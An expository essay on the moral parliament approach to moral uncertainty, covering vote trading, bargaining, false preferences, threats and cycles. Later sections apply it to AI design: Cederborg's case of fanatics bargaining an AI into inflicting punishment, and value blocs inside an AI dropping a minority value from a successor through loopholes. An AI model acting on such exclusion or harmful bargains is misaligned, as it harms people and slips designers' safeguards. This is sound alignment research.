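The computer engineer Wei Dai devised a puzzle that shows how far such deals could go. People once thought the universe might support unlimited computation. Dai uses an estimate that it can support about 10^120 operations before it can no longer sustain life or thought, which is tiny compared with some of the possibilities people had considered.

Imagine two people who think that 10^120 and a vastly larger number are equally likely. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about welfare however far in the future it occurs. Eve is an egoist who cares mostly about the near future. They agree that if the universe turns out to be small, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, worth $1 million. If it turns out to be vast, Eve will give Tom $100,000. Eve's expected gain is $450,000. Tom is happy too, because in a vast universe even a little more money to improve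 humanity's prospects could do incomparably more good.

Delegates in a moral parliament could make the same bet with votes. Those who care most about the distant future would trade their influence in a small universe for more influence in a vast one. We now seem to live in the small one, so delegates who care little about the distant future would control the parliament. You would therefore have to neglect the long-term future even if you still had high credence in theories that make it important and even though 10^120 operations leave room for a future of immense value.

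You could refuse to recognise such deals, but the parliament would then miss trades that every theory's delegates would have welcomed at the time. You could instead recognise only the deals the delegates would have made if they had known what you know now. This would exclude Tom's bet, because he would not have bet everything against a small universe if he had known he lived in one.

The second answer removes the puzzle, but if applied consistently, it also removes the veil of ignorance. Delegates who knew that you would face only one decision would have no reason to trade over others. You could keep the veil and avoid the puzzle only if the delegates knew the facts about the world but not which decisions you will face. The two are hard to separate, because the size of the universe affects which decisions are worth considering.

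### How much to put on the agenda

Newberry and Ord describe a dilemma about how many decisions each vote should cover. If the parliament takes narrow decisions one at a time, delegates cannot trade an early vote that hardly matters to them for a later one that matters a great deal. You may then make a series of decisions that is worse, according to every theory, than another series you could have chosen. Combining decisions reduces this problem, and a single vote on everything you will ever do would remove it. But nobody can think through a lifetime of possible decisions, and such a vote would also have to allow for changes in your credences as you learned more about ethics.

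Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Decision theorists generally regard a model of all a person's choices as the most fundamental, but in practice people can only consider a few at a time. A useful theory should give roughly the same answer either way. Expected choiceworthiness does so when the issues are independent under each theory and you use the same common scale throughout, because the best package then combines the best option on each issue. The Nash bargain does not, as Jenny's coin flips show, so any agenda that covers less than a whole life looks arbitrary.

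Newberry and Ord leave the size of the agenda to common sense. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a more definite rule, decisionism, under which your options are all the plans you can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the money together, so she should bundle them. Almost nobody can settle on a plan for every contingency in the rest of their life, so the agenda stays manageable.

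Decisionism gives a sensible answer in Jenny's case, but it makes a minor value's success depend partly on luck. If Jenny made her first choice the day before she learned about the $1 million, she could not combine the two choices. Someone who planned years ahead might make more concessions to minor values than someone with identical credences who planned one day at a time. Kaczmarek and colleagues also leave open exactly what it takes to be able to decide on something. They add that averaging also has a small-worlds problem if you rescale the theories' scores to make them comparable.

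### Giving each theory a share of the money

Some philosophers divide a person's resources among moral theories, in proportion to her credence in each, before any bargaining begins. Lloyd (2022), in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, describes an investment banker who plans to give most of her lifetime earnings to charity. She has 60% credence in a theory on which global health charities are by far the best choice, and 40% in one that favours fighting climate change for the sake of future generations. On Lloyd's approach, 60% of her donations go to global health and 40% to the climate. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, divides resources in the same way, then lets the theories' representatives bargain over how to use them.

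Lloyd and Plant later worked with Patrick Kaczmarek to develop the idea into Moral Marketplace Theory. In one of their cases, Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming children does five times as much good as a dollar spent on soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory on which the reverse is true. If the two theories' scales are comparable, each dollar she moves from soup kitchens to deworming adds 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 points of expected choiceworthiness, so she would give everything to deworming if she averaged across the theories. In the marketplace, each representative controls a share of the money and has nothing to gain from a trade, so Jane gives 60% to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens.

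The marketplace has a fairly natural disagreement point: each representative spends her own share as she likes. With this point, the Nash formula can also settle Jane's earlier choice between fertility, contraception and bed nets. Suppose spending everything on fertility scores 10 for total utilitarianism and −10 for anti-natalism, spending it all on contraception reverses those scores, and spending it all on bed nets scores 3 for both. Dividing the money equally between fertility and contraception leaves each side with 0. Spending everything on bed nets gives the highest available product of gains, 3 × 3 = 9.

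Kaczmarek and colleagues think that dividing resources this way also keeps morality from becoming too demanding. They describe George, who has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car and receives a letter asking him to donate the money to prevent malaria. He is confident that giving is optional but has some sympathy with Singer's view that it is a duty. Singer's representative can spend her small share on bed nets but has nothing to trade for the rest of the money. George therefore has to give only the share that matches his credence in Singer's view, though he may give all the money.

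The weighted Nash formula can also divide a budget in proportion to credence. It does so when two theories favour different charities, each extra dollar to a charity does as much good as the last, and the disagreement point is the worst result for each theory. But the formula rates a 60–40 split no higher than a lottery that gives one charity a 60% chance of the whole budget and the other a 40% chance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the lottery.

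Giving each theory a share of your money does not help with choices that cannot be divided. Suppose you can save two strangers from a trolley only by pushing a man in front of it, and you have 10% credence in a theory that tells you to push him. In one version of the marketplace, each theory gets a lottery ticket, so you push him with 10% probability. Of the three philosophers, one finds this version plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". In their other version, you take whichever option the lottery makes most likely, as in Newberry and Ord's parliament, so you don't push him.

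### Whether bargaining is better than averaging

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have changed their verdict on bargaining. In their 2019 draft, they tentatively concluded that it was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. That version puts theories on a common scale by equalising the spread of their scores. Like bargaining, it takes into account how much one issue matters compared with another under each theory, so bargaining has no special advantage in that respect.

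They objected to bargaining mainly because of the problem of small worlds and because the formula treats a gamble as equal to a real compromise. They thought the best way to resist their conclusion was to appeal to fanaticism, since bargaining is somewhat less prone to it.

Kaczmarek and colleagues report that the version published in 2024 concludes that bargaining is not obviously superior to maximising expected choiceworthiness, but "neither is it clearly inferior".

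Kaczmarek and colleagues are more optimistic. They think decisionism can answer the small-worlds objection, and that taking the most likely option avoids acting on lotteries. But taking the most likely option also removes the small chance a minor theory would have had of getting its way in any decision where it could neither buy what it wanted nor make a deal.

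## Threats and false preferences

The bargains so far have relied on delegates who describe their stakes truthfully and accept any deal that leaves them better off. Real negotiators often do neither, and a clever delegate might overstate how much she cares about an issue, threaten to vote for something the others dread, or refuse a good offer in the hope of a better one.

### Pretending to care

In the two-issue example, M's delegates care so little about human safety that they can give it up completely in return for H's ten votes on everything else. Suppose they claim their stake in human safety is 50 when it is really 1. If H's delegates believe this, they will think M can spare at most 20 votes on human safety, which is the limit for a stake of 50.

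| | H expects | M expects, by its true stakes |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 10.1 | 90.9 |
| Full trade between honest delegates | 100 | 100 |
| Best deal H can get after M's lie | 30 | 100.7 |

In the actual count, H has 30 votes on human safety and loses the whole issue because of M's lie. M gains less than a point from the lie, by its own delegates' estimate. A smaller lie would also have worked, since any claimed stake of 25 or more would have kept H short of the 51 votes it needs.

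H's delegates can lie too. To justify demanding all 90 of M's votes on human safety, they could claim a stake of 900 in everything else, nine times their stake in human safety. If both blocs lie like this, M seems unable to sell more than 20 votes and H seems unwilling to accept fewer than 90, so they make no deal. M then wins both issues in the actual count and only H is worse off, although the delegates think the failure hurts both sides.

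A participant in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* expected every rational delegate to exaggerate, because delegates can ask for more in return for conceding an issue they feel strongly about than one they are nearly indifferent to. If all delegates claim to feel as strongly as possible about everything, they will trade votes one for one. H would then swap its ten votes on everything else for ten on human safety, and would still lose that issue by 80 votes to 20. Another participant considered such exchange rates a flaw in the model and saw no disadvantage in decreeing that delegates reveal their true preferences.

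### Honesty by stipulation

Voters can also gain by misrepresenting their preferences on the ballot. Someone whose favourite has no chance may vote for her second choice to keep out her third. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that this problem is almost unavoidable. Suppose voters rank three or more options, any of which could win, and the rule picks a winner without using chance. Unless one particular voter always gets her way, somebody will sometimes be able to get a result she prefers by giving a false ranking.

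Newberry and Ord reply that we can sidestep the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem in an imagined parliament by stipulating what the delegates know, just as we do to keep up the pretence of a lottery. A delegate who doesn't know how to gain from a false ballot has no reason to cast one.

The imagined lottery already removes the temptation at the voting stage. If a delegate believes her vote adds one percentage point to an option's chance, she does best by voting for her favourite, unless she has promised otherwise. But she may gain by lying during negotiations, as M did. So the delegates must also be honest about their stakes, or know one another's.

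The assumption that delegates report their preferences truthfully is a modest one when the parliament is in your own head. You need to know what each theory has at stake before you can imagine its delegates negotiating, so you would notice if one of them lied. The assumption is harder to defend when the delegates represent real people, who may have reasons to mislead whoever records their preferences.

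Keeping delegates ignorant can also do harm. In Harras's example, 90 delegates let a terrible option win because they didn't know they had a reason to vote strategically.

### Threats and hard bargaining

Delegates who never lie about their preferences could still make threats. In a comment on Bostrom's post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky worried that delegates might threaten to support an extremely harmful policy to gain leverage over the others.

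Suppose M's stake in human safety really is 50 points, so H cannot win the issue by trading its votes. Another motion includes an option that would make M lose 500 points and H lose 5. Nobody wants this option, but H's delegates announce that they will vote for it unless M concedes human safety. Everyone believes that their ten votes would give the option a 10% chance, so M would expect to lose 50 points if they did. M would lose only 45 by giving up its 90% chance of winning human safety, so it gives in.

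The threat works because of the lottery. If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes wins, the other 90 would have no reason to fear ten votes for a policy they oppose. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought a majority threshold might be worth keeping for this reason.

A ban on threats would protect minor values as well as majorities, because large blocs can make threats too, and theirs are more frightening. For example, M could threaten H with a 90% chance of something H dreads.

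Bostrom's ban on blackmail would cover such threats, but he did not fully specify it. One way to complete it would be to require each delegate, when there is no deal, to vote as she would if nobody could respond to her. H's delegates would fail this test, because voting for the harmful option would lose them half a point and gain them only leverage.

This ban would not stop a delegate from holding out for better terms. With the original stakes, M could offer 39 votes on human safety for all ten of H's votes on everything else, and refuse to go higher. H would expect 49 points from this offer, compared with 10.1 without a deal, so its delegates have a strong reason to accept. M would expect 100.51 points, about half a point more than from the full trade. But in the actual count, H would have 49 votes on human safety and lose. M has not lied, and its only threat is to walk away, which delegates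 must be able to do in order to bargain.

### Replacing clever delegates with a fixed procedure

One participant in the discussion proposed replacing each delegate's intelligence with a fixed procedure for deciding which deals to accept. Clever delegates might invent tactics nobody had foreseen, especially if a superintelligent AI ran the parliament, and the participant doubted that such tactics would bring the parliament's decisions closer to the right answer.

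The same participant suggested that philosophers could go further and design a procedure merely inspired by parliaments. They could write several lists of conditions that a good method should meet, choose the list that best fitted people's intuitions, and look for a procedure that provably met those conditions.

In another suggestion, two delegates divide motions the way two children share a cake. One sorts some of the motions into two piles, the other chooses a pile, and each decides how both will vote on the motions in her pile. This leaves little room for haggling, but the participant who suggested it did not know how delegates should choose motions and partners, or whether they could refuse to take part. It would also do little for H, which would end up with only 20 votes on human safety if each of its ten delegates did this once with a different member of M.

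The Nash formula is a more developed procedure of this kind. It fixes the terms of the deal, so nobody can gain by holding out. If the disagreement point is a lottery over sincere votes, threats cannot change it. But lies can still change the outcome. With that disagreement point, M could reduce H's chance of winning human safety from certainty to about 12% by claiming a stake of 50. The formula therefore also needs honest delegates, and with them it would deal with exaggeration, threats and hard bargaining.

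### The fanatics' bargain

Thomas Cederborg (2023) argues in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that even a parliament of honest delegates can reach a terrible decision. The parliament he criticizes represents people and guides an AI. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal for what an extremely advanced AI should do. Yudkowsky explains in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* that the AI would do roughly what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly. People might still disagree even then, and Yudkowsky cites Bostrom's parliament as a way for a few people with strong preferences to counterbalance many with weak ones.

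In Cederborg's thought experiment, every person has a delegate who represents them perfectly, and the parliament holds a single vote on what the AI should do.

1. A few fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves to suffer as much as possible.
2. The delegates believe in the lottery, so they think that even a few votes for this maximum punishment would give it a small chance.
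3. The fanatics would exchange that small chance for a large chance of a lesser punishment.
4. Everyone else dreads the maximum punishment so much that they would accept the lesser one to avoid any risk of it.
5. Nearly all the delegates therefore vote for the lesser punishment, and the AI carries it out.

The lesser punishment could itself be horrific, provided that a clever AI could think of something far worse.

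Some invented numbers show how the deal works in a parliament of 100 with one fanatic:

| | Score for the 99 others | Score for the fanatic |
|---|---|---|
| The others' favourite future | 1 | 0 |
| Lesser punishment | −50 | 80 |
| Maximum punishment | −10,000 | 100 |
| Lottery without a deal | −99.01 | 1 |

Both sides prefer the lesser punishment to the lottery, so they have a reason to agree on it. But without a deal, the others' favourite future would have won the actual count by 99 votes to 1.

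They could also agree on a much milder deal, in which the others gave three votes to the lesser punishment and the fanatic voted for their favourite future. She would then expect 2.4 points instead of 1, and the favourite future would win by 97 votes to 3. The result depends on how well each side bargains. With the lottery as the disagreement point, the Nash formula gives the lesser punishment about a 3% chance if the exponents match each side's share of the delegates, and about 99% if the exponents are equal. But if the maximum punishment were a hundred times worse for the others, the lesser punishment would be certain even with exponents that match the shares. The fanatic does not always get her way, but the more the others fear the outcome she wants, the more influence she has.

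Cederborg makes this point more simply in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), with the example of Bill, who believes that everyone else deserves to suffer. If Bill wants the AI to inflict a minor harm, the others will concede little to stop him from voting for it, but he can ask for much more if the harm he wants is serious.

In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed with Cederborg and gave an example in which 1% of people want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. From the lottery, the other 99% expect

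0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

This is worse than getting nothing, so they would give up the entire future to avoid the lottery. Yudkowsky considered this more than enough reason not to start negotiations from such a lottery.

### Why a ban on blackmail does not help

The fanatics sincerely want the maximum punishment more than anything else, so they would vote for it even if nobody could respond. A ban on blackmail therefore does not apply to them, and a rule requiring honesty makes no difference because they are already honest. A fixed procedure for accepting deals would count their preferences like anyone else's.

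The argument assumes that the fanatics are willing to trade. If a fanatic's scores were the exact opposite of everyone else's, any deal that was better for the others would be worse for her, so there would be no deal and the majority would win the actual count. Some fanatics might also change their minds once they knew more and had considered all the arguments, but the thought experiment requires only a few who did not and who were open to a deal.

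Cederborg considers other ways to avoid the problem. Removing the lottery would end the fanatics' leverage, but it would also restore the absolute power of a united majority, which could then harm everyone else even if it cared little about doing so. The parliament could instead consider only options that make nobody worse off. But among billions of people, somebody would object to anything the AI did, including doing nothing, so the delegates would have no options to vote on.

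Adding up everyone's preferences has a different weakness, even if the AI first rescales each person's scores to have the same variance. Cederborg imagines Bob, who finds only one outcome acceptable and thinks all the others are equally bad. With *n* possible outcomes, rescaling makes the gap between Bob's score for that outcome and his score for the rest about √*n*. For someone who finds half the outcomes good and half bad, the gap is 2. With a million outcomes, Bob therefore counts as much as about 500 such people, and a powerful AI would have far more outcomes than that to choose from.

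### Giving people a say over preferences about them

Cederborg's own remedy is to limit which preferences count. The AI would consider a preference about a person, whom he calls Steve, only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI considering it. The same rule would protect everyone else the AI serves. The AI would ignore the fanatics' wish to punish heretics, so the others would have nothing to fear from their votes and no reason to accept the lesser punishment.

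The rule depends on what counts as concern for someone's well-being. A fanatic might sincerely believe that suffering would save Steve's soul. Cederborg thinks almost any common-sense reading of the rule would still remove the threat. But the rule might also exclude reasonable preferences, such as wanting to imprison a violent criminal who would rather be free. It also protects only the people whose preferences guide the AI, so it does not cover animals. Cederborg offers the rule as a starting point for many possible designs, and regards giving people this kind of influence as necessary but not sufficient for a safe design.

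### Cruel values and kind ones

Bostrom designed the parliament for one person's moral uncertainty, where this problem is less serious. Cederborg and Chi argue in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* (2024) that a person is unlikely to believe in moral theories that demand harm to one another, but that among billions of people some will want to hurt others.

However, a theory's delegates can gain this kind of leverage without being hostile to anyone, as long as their favourite option is one that another theory ranks as terrible. An anti-natalist might favour an end to all births, which a total utilitarian might see as the worst possible catastrophe. If that option were on the agenda, a single anti-natalist delegate could win large concessions from the utilitarians. A private person almost never has such an option, though a very powerful AI might. This may better explain why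 the problem rarely arises in the original model.

The parliament limits how much a theory can gain from its own enormous stakes, but not how much it can gain from outcomes that other theories consider terrible. If H's delegates wanted an outcome that M considers terrible, M's delegates would make concessions worth up to H's weight multiplied by the harm M assigns to that outcome, which could be almost unlimited.

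A voting rule that lets small blocs win what they care about most will help cruel blocs as well as kind ones, and the cruel blocs may have more to bargain with. Yudkowsky used the parliament to explain how a small minority that cared strongly about animals could protect them from a majority with little to gain from hurting them. His note about hell comes directly after that example.

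## Whether bargains last

Bargains can fail even when delegates are honest and never threaten one another. A series of separate votes can bring the parliament back to where it started. A bloc that already has its concession may refuse to do what it promised in return, and a majority may decide that it would lose less by removing a small bloc from the parliament than by continuing to trade with it.

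### Votes that go round in a circle

Suppose you have equal credence in three theories, which score three options as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Theory 2 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Theory 3 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

These are the same rankings as in the example for Arrow's theorem. With only two options on the agenda, the delegates have nothing to trade, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each time with two thirds of the votes. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect, which the parliament shares with the rule of choosing the option most likely to be permissible.

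A person with such preferences can lose out. Suppose you start with B, and somebody offers to swap it for A for a fee that every theory counts as a loss of 1 point. Theories 1 and 3 each gain 10 points from the swap, so they vote to accept. You are then offered C in exchange for A at the same fee, which Theories 2 and 3 accept, and then B in exchange for C, again at the same fee, which Theories 1 and 2 accept. You have B again, and by every theory's standards you are 3 points worse off than if you had refused all three offers.

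If the delegates had known that all three offers were coming, they would have agreed to refuse them, but the cycle itself would remain. One participant in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* had proved, in a paper with Ord and William MacAskill, that similar methods produce cycles if they are applied after the available options are known. The participant thought much the same proof would apply to the parliament, and so favoured bargaining behind a veil of ignorance. The veil would not help in this example, because each option's scores add up to 30 across the three theories. Any change to the parliament's choices that helped one theory would hurt another, so the delegates would find no deal to make.

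Separate votes can also waste points without a cycle. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy use a game in which a committee of three votes on three proposals. Each proposal gives one member 6 points and takes 2 points from each of the other two. If members vote only for proposals that benefit them, each proposal fails two to one and everyone gets 0 points. If all three proposals passed, each member would gain 2 points.

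A single vote on the whole series would prevent these losses, but a vote that covered a lifetime of decisions would be unmanageable.

Newberry and Ord think avoiding fanaticism almost requires accepting cycles. They rely on a 2013 result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead about uncertainty over facts. Suppose you are certain to get one extra year of good life, and somebody offers to make the prize ten times as large if you accept a 0.1% smaller chance of winning it. That seems a good deal, and so does the next offer on the same terms. After accepting 10,000 such offers, you have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of an unimaginably large prize, and further offers would make the chance as small as you like.

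If you accept every offer and stand by the result, you are reckless in the way a fanatic is. If you refuse one, you are timid, because you give up a prize ten times as large to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other possibility is to prefer each gamble to the one before it but the certain year to the last gamble, which makes your preferences cyclic.

This weakens the objection to the parliament, because any rival method that avoids cycles must be either reckless or timid. It does not show that accepting cycles is better than accepting recklessness or timidity. Newberry and Ord suggest looking for timid methods of handling moral uncertainty.

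### Who pays first

A trade can also fail because one side has to cast its promised vote before the other. In the two-issue example, each bloc expects to gain by cheating once the other has voted as promised, and a bloc that keeps its promise and gets nothing back is worse off than with no deal. So if the parliament votes on the issues one at a time, neither bloc will go first.

Cheating by the other side is much more dangerous for H than for M. If M cheats, H loses human safety completely, whereas M wins everything else by 90 votes to 10 in the actual count even if H cheats. M's delegates cannot rely on winning, however, because they believe that a lottery decides the outcome.

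Fischbacher and Schudy tested how people behave in this situation, using the game with three proposals. The 225 participants played 12 rounds and changed groups after each one, so they could not build reputations. They also could not talk or make binding agreements. Purely selfish members who thought ahead would have rejected every proposal that did not benefit them. The table shows how often people voted for proposals that lost them points.

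| | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot, random order | 35% | 22% | 10% |
| Open ballot, random order | 67% | 40% | 15% |
| Secret ballot, a chair sets the order | 45% | 32% | 20% |
| Open ballot, a chair sets the order | 75% | 51% | 28% |

Early supporters often got nothing back. With open ballots and a random order, the member whose proposal came first returned the second member's support only 39% of the time, and the third member's only 25% of the time. Giving support early was still worthwhile on average, because members who gave none almost never received any. Supporting the first proposal gained the second member 1.15 points with open ballots, but lost them 0.31 points with secret ones.

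The chairs understood the advantage of going first. They put their own proposals at the top of the agenda in 61% of rounds and did so more often as they gained experience.

In an earlier experiment, Fischbacher and Schudy (2010) found that when open ballots made informal trades possible, members frequently rejected efficient reforms that covered everything in a single package. Some may have hoped to collect a favour early and avoid repaying it.

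A participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed selling votes outright. If M hands over its votes on human safety and receives H's votes on everything else, neither can take them back. When the delegates are imaginary, you can stipulate that they do this, or that they always keep their promises. But you still have to carry out the decision yourself. If the utilitarian delegates accept a selfish holiday this year in return for a donation next year, the deal lasts only if you make the donation after the holiday.

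Repeated dealings give both sides a reason to keep their word. Charroin and Vanberg describe a 2024 model by Macé and Treibich in which a committee votes on one project after another. Members support projects that benefit the group, even when it leaves them somewhat worse off, because they expect to benefit later. This cooperation fails only when members' interests are strongly opposed.

The two-issue example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose the same two issues keep coming up, and H responds to a broken promise by never trading again. By its delegates' estimate, M gains 0.9 points by cheating once but loses 9.1 points in every later round. If there is always a chance *p* of another round, M's expected loss is

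9.1 × *p*/(1 − *p*)

This is greater than 0.9 whenever *p* is above 9%, so M keeps its promise even if another round is fairly unlikely. But the prospect of another round doesn't protect H if the current decision settles human safety permanently, or if M can remove H before the next round.

### Whether trading ever stops

Even if nobody can break a deal, one trade may give other delegates a reason to make another, which gives the first traders a reason to make a third. William Riker and Steven Brams suspected that this could go on forever unless strict limits applied.

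Casella and Palfrey (2018), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, proved that trading can always reach a stopping point. In their model, committee members swap ballots, each for a single issue, before the committee decides each issue by majority. Members judge a swap only by what would happen if the committee voted immediately afterwards. From any starting point, some series of swaps leads to a stable distribution of ballots, in which no group can make a swap that all its members would gain from. If every beneficial swap always has some chance of happening next, trading will eventually stop.

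They also proved that trading must stop, whatever the order of the swaps, if people trade only in pairs and exchange no more ballots than they need to change the results. Each person can be given a score by multiplying the number of ballots they hold on each issue by their stake in it, then adding up the results. A swap normally raises both traders' scores, because each gives up ballots on an issue that matters less to them for ballots on one that matters more. Exceptions can occur only a limited number of times, and because the number of ballots is fixed, the scores cannot keep rising.

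When larger groups trade votes, their trades can lead back to where they started. In one of Casella and Palfrey's examples, seven people vote on four proposals. Each of the first four people gains 2 points if their favourite proposal passes and loses 1 point for each other proposal that passes. The remaining three people want everything to pass. The table tracks the first four people.

| | Proposals that pass | Score for persons 1 and 2 | Score for persons 3 and 4 |
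|---|---|---|---|
| Before trading | All four | −1 | −1 |
| All four people agree to swap ballots | None | 0 | 0 |
| Persons 1 and 2 swap back | The favourites of 1 and 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Persons 3 and 4 swap back | All four | −1 | −1 |

Everyone who takes part in a swap gains from it, and nobody cheats, but they end up where they started and could make the original agreement again. A person who looked further ahead might not swap back. Casella and Palfrey leave open whether limiting how often people can trade the same vote would help.

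The imagined lottery does not remove this problem. Each swap in the table now changes the chances of some results rather than the results themselves, but everyone taking part still expects to gain. Pairs still cannot keep trading forever, as long as delegates swap votes only on issues where they disagree, because the gain each expects from a swap under the lottery is proportional to the rise in her score.

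If the parliament lets only pairs of delegates trade, the trading will eventually stop, but it may leave everybody worse off, as it does the three voters in Riker and Brams's paradox. Letting larger groups trade can get the delegates out of such a result, but the trading may then never stop.

In practice, people who trade votes seem to settle fairly well. Casella and Palfrey (2017), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, had students trade votes in committees of five through a computer, which made every trade binding. When the committees had two issues to decide, 76% of the final vote distributions were stable, compared with 64% when they had three. More than 80% were at most one trade away from stability, and the committees moved towards it faster than simulated traders who swapped at random.

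However, the students did not closely follow the steps the theory predicted. Most of their trades did not immediately benefit both sides. They often gathered extra votes on the issues they cared about most without changing any result, perhaps to guard against later trades by others. Although 96% of the groups traded at least once, the final decisions were often the same as they would have been without trading.

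Talking may help people avoid bad outcomes. Charroin and Vanberg report that in a 1980 experiment by McKelvey and Ordeshook, groups sometimes reached results that were worse for everyone, but much less often when they could communicate freely. Delegates in a moral parliament can be allowed to talk without limit.

With only two blocs, as in the two-issue example, one full trade leaves nothing more to exchange. But a result can also be stable without any trade. Casella and Palfrey point out that the distribution of votes is always stable if one person holds a majority on every issue, because nobody can offer that person anything worth having. M would be in this position if it could remove H.

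### Designing a successor without the minority

Participants in the MIRIx workshops in Boston, part of a series on problems of interest to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered how this might happen in an AI and described the problem in the LessWrong discussion, calling it ensemble stability. Suppose several value systems control an AI through something like voting, and the AI is about to build a more powerful successor, which it could give only some of its present values. The value systems that would be included vote for this and those that would be left out vote against it, so if the first group has a majority, the others disappear.

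H's delegates would care about human safety as much as ever, but the successor would have no delegates to represent it. This differs from an AI giving up a value because it changed its mind on reflection.

In the two-issue example, M scores 100 from the full trade, but 101 if it leaves H out of the successor and wins both issues. The gain is only one point, but M gets it every time the issues come up. H also cannot respond to the broken promise by refusing to trade again, since it will not be in the successor.

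People in M's position are not very generous. Battaglini and Mechtenberg (2013), in *When do conflicting parties share political power?*, divided participants into yellows and blues with opposite interests. The yellows, who knew they were probably the majority, chose whether the whole group would use majority rule or a random-dictator lottery. About 60% of participants acted in the yellows' narrow interest more than 95% of the time.

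The yellows became much more willing to share power when the blues could punish them. In one version, a blue could give up 1 point to take a larger sum from every yellow after the vote. In another, the blues could end the game before the vote. The blues often used these powers, although a purely selfish player never would.

The experiment is a harsh test of sharing, because the groups had only one issue to decide and the yellows could get nothing in return. H, by contrast, has votes to trade. But a value left out of a successor cannot punish anyone, and the parliament's ban on threats might keep H from using punishment as leverage beforehand.

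### Whether fear of exclusion protects both sides

The imagined lottery might protect H by making M fear being the one left out, but that depends on which successors are on the agenda. The table shows what the delegates expect.

| | M expects | H expects |
|---|---|---|
| A successor with both blocs, which make the full trade | 100 | 100 |
| A vote on leaving out H, with the full trade if the motion fails | 100.9 | 10 |
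| A vote between a successor with only M and one with only H | 90.9 | 10.1 |

If the only question is whether to leave out H, M prefers a vote to a deal, because the worst that can happen is that it has to make the trade after all. But if H's delegates can propose a successor without M, M thinks it has a 10% chance of losing everything, so it prefers a deal that keeps both blocs. H could make this proposal, since delegates can introduce new options. The threat would be credible, because H's favourite option is a successor with only its own values.

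Even then, very small blocs get little protection. M agrees to keep H only under the same condition as for a full vote trade, so if H's weight is one in a million, M will prefer to risk the vote unless it loses almost nothing by making the concession.

The protection also depends entirely on the delegates' false belief in the lottery. In the actual count, M's successor beats H's by 90 votes to 10. Hiding the actual rule from the value systems inside a real AI would be much harder than hiding it from imaginary delegates, especially if the AI has to decide how its successor will make decisions. Once M's delegates understood the rule, they would know they could have 101 points for certain.

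### Agreeing in advance

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that the delegates could agree never to vote for exclusion. They would make this agreement before knowing which motions would come up or in what order, when any of them might be excluded. But the participant added that some delegates might refuse to sign if they expected a chance to shut out their opponents first.

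Suppose M can propose leaving out H before H can propose leaving out M. If both motions fail, the blocs make the full trade. M thinks its own motion has a 90% chance of passing. If it fails, M thinks H's motion has a 10% chance. M therefore expects

0.9 × 101 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 99.9

This is slightly less than the 100 points M would get from keeping H and trading, so M signs the agreement. But if M's stake in human safety were 2 instead of 1, M would expect 100.8 points from striking first and would refuse to sign.

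Without the chance to strike first, M would have been willing to trade as long as its stake in human safety was below about 11. That chance lowers the limit to about 1.1. In general, the condition for M to sign is

*c*/*B* < *w*²/(1 − *w*)

where, as before, *w* is H's weight, and *c* and *B* are M's stakes in human safety and everything else. For a bloc with a tenth of the delegates, this is ten times as strict as the condition for a full trade. For a bloc with a weight of one in a million, it is a million times as strict.

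Even if M signs the agreement, somebody has to enforce it. M could still vote to build a successor without H, and nobody in that successor would have a reason to object. H could protect itself only if M were unable to break the agreement.

### A special rule for successors

The AI's designers could instead prevent the delegates from deciding the question. For example, they could require every successor to give each value system the same weight as before. Then M could not remove H by winning a vote, even if it moved first.

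The workshop participants considered a rule of this kind, but thought it would be hard to define a successor without leaving loopholes. Suppose the rule bars M's delegates from building a new AI that leaves out H. They might still have the present AI write a program that makes most of its decisions, or train an assistant with only M's values and follow its advice. They could also keep H's ten delegates in the successor but prevent them from proposing options or trading votes.

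Giving every value system a veto over new designs would make some of these tricks harder, because H could reject any design it distrusted. But H could also demand far more than human safety in return for approving a successor that M badly wanted. If the veto covered every program the AI wrote, H could do this many times a day.

Another participant noted that building a successor without some of the values is almost the same as forming a permanent majority bloc. When M was split into two blocs of 45, H could sell its ten votes to either bloc. If the two blocs make a binding promise always to vote together, H loses that influence even though no one has built a successor. The rule would therefore have to prohibit some binding promises between delegates and allow others, because H can safely trade away its votes only after M makes a binding promise.

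## Would an AI that cares a little about humans treat them well?

Engineers who built an AI that decides by parliament could choose the parliament's rules, just as a person can when imagining one. The hope that an AI would treat people well because it cares about them a little depends instead on a prediction that its own values will interact the way bargaining delegates do, under rules that nobody chooses.

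### A parliament that engineers could build

An AI with good values might lose them after encountering a persuasive argument. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, worry in particular about arguments that natural selection shaped our values without regard to moral truth, so we have no good reason to trust them. A powerful AI that accepted such an argument might stop caring about things its developers taught it to care about.

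Their remedy is a parliament of several AIs that differ in their design, training data or instructions. The members can affect the physical world only through their votes, and the parliament acts only when enough of them agree. An argument that misleads one member will probably not mislead them all, so a mistake should usually lead to inaction, which people can correct by updating the members.

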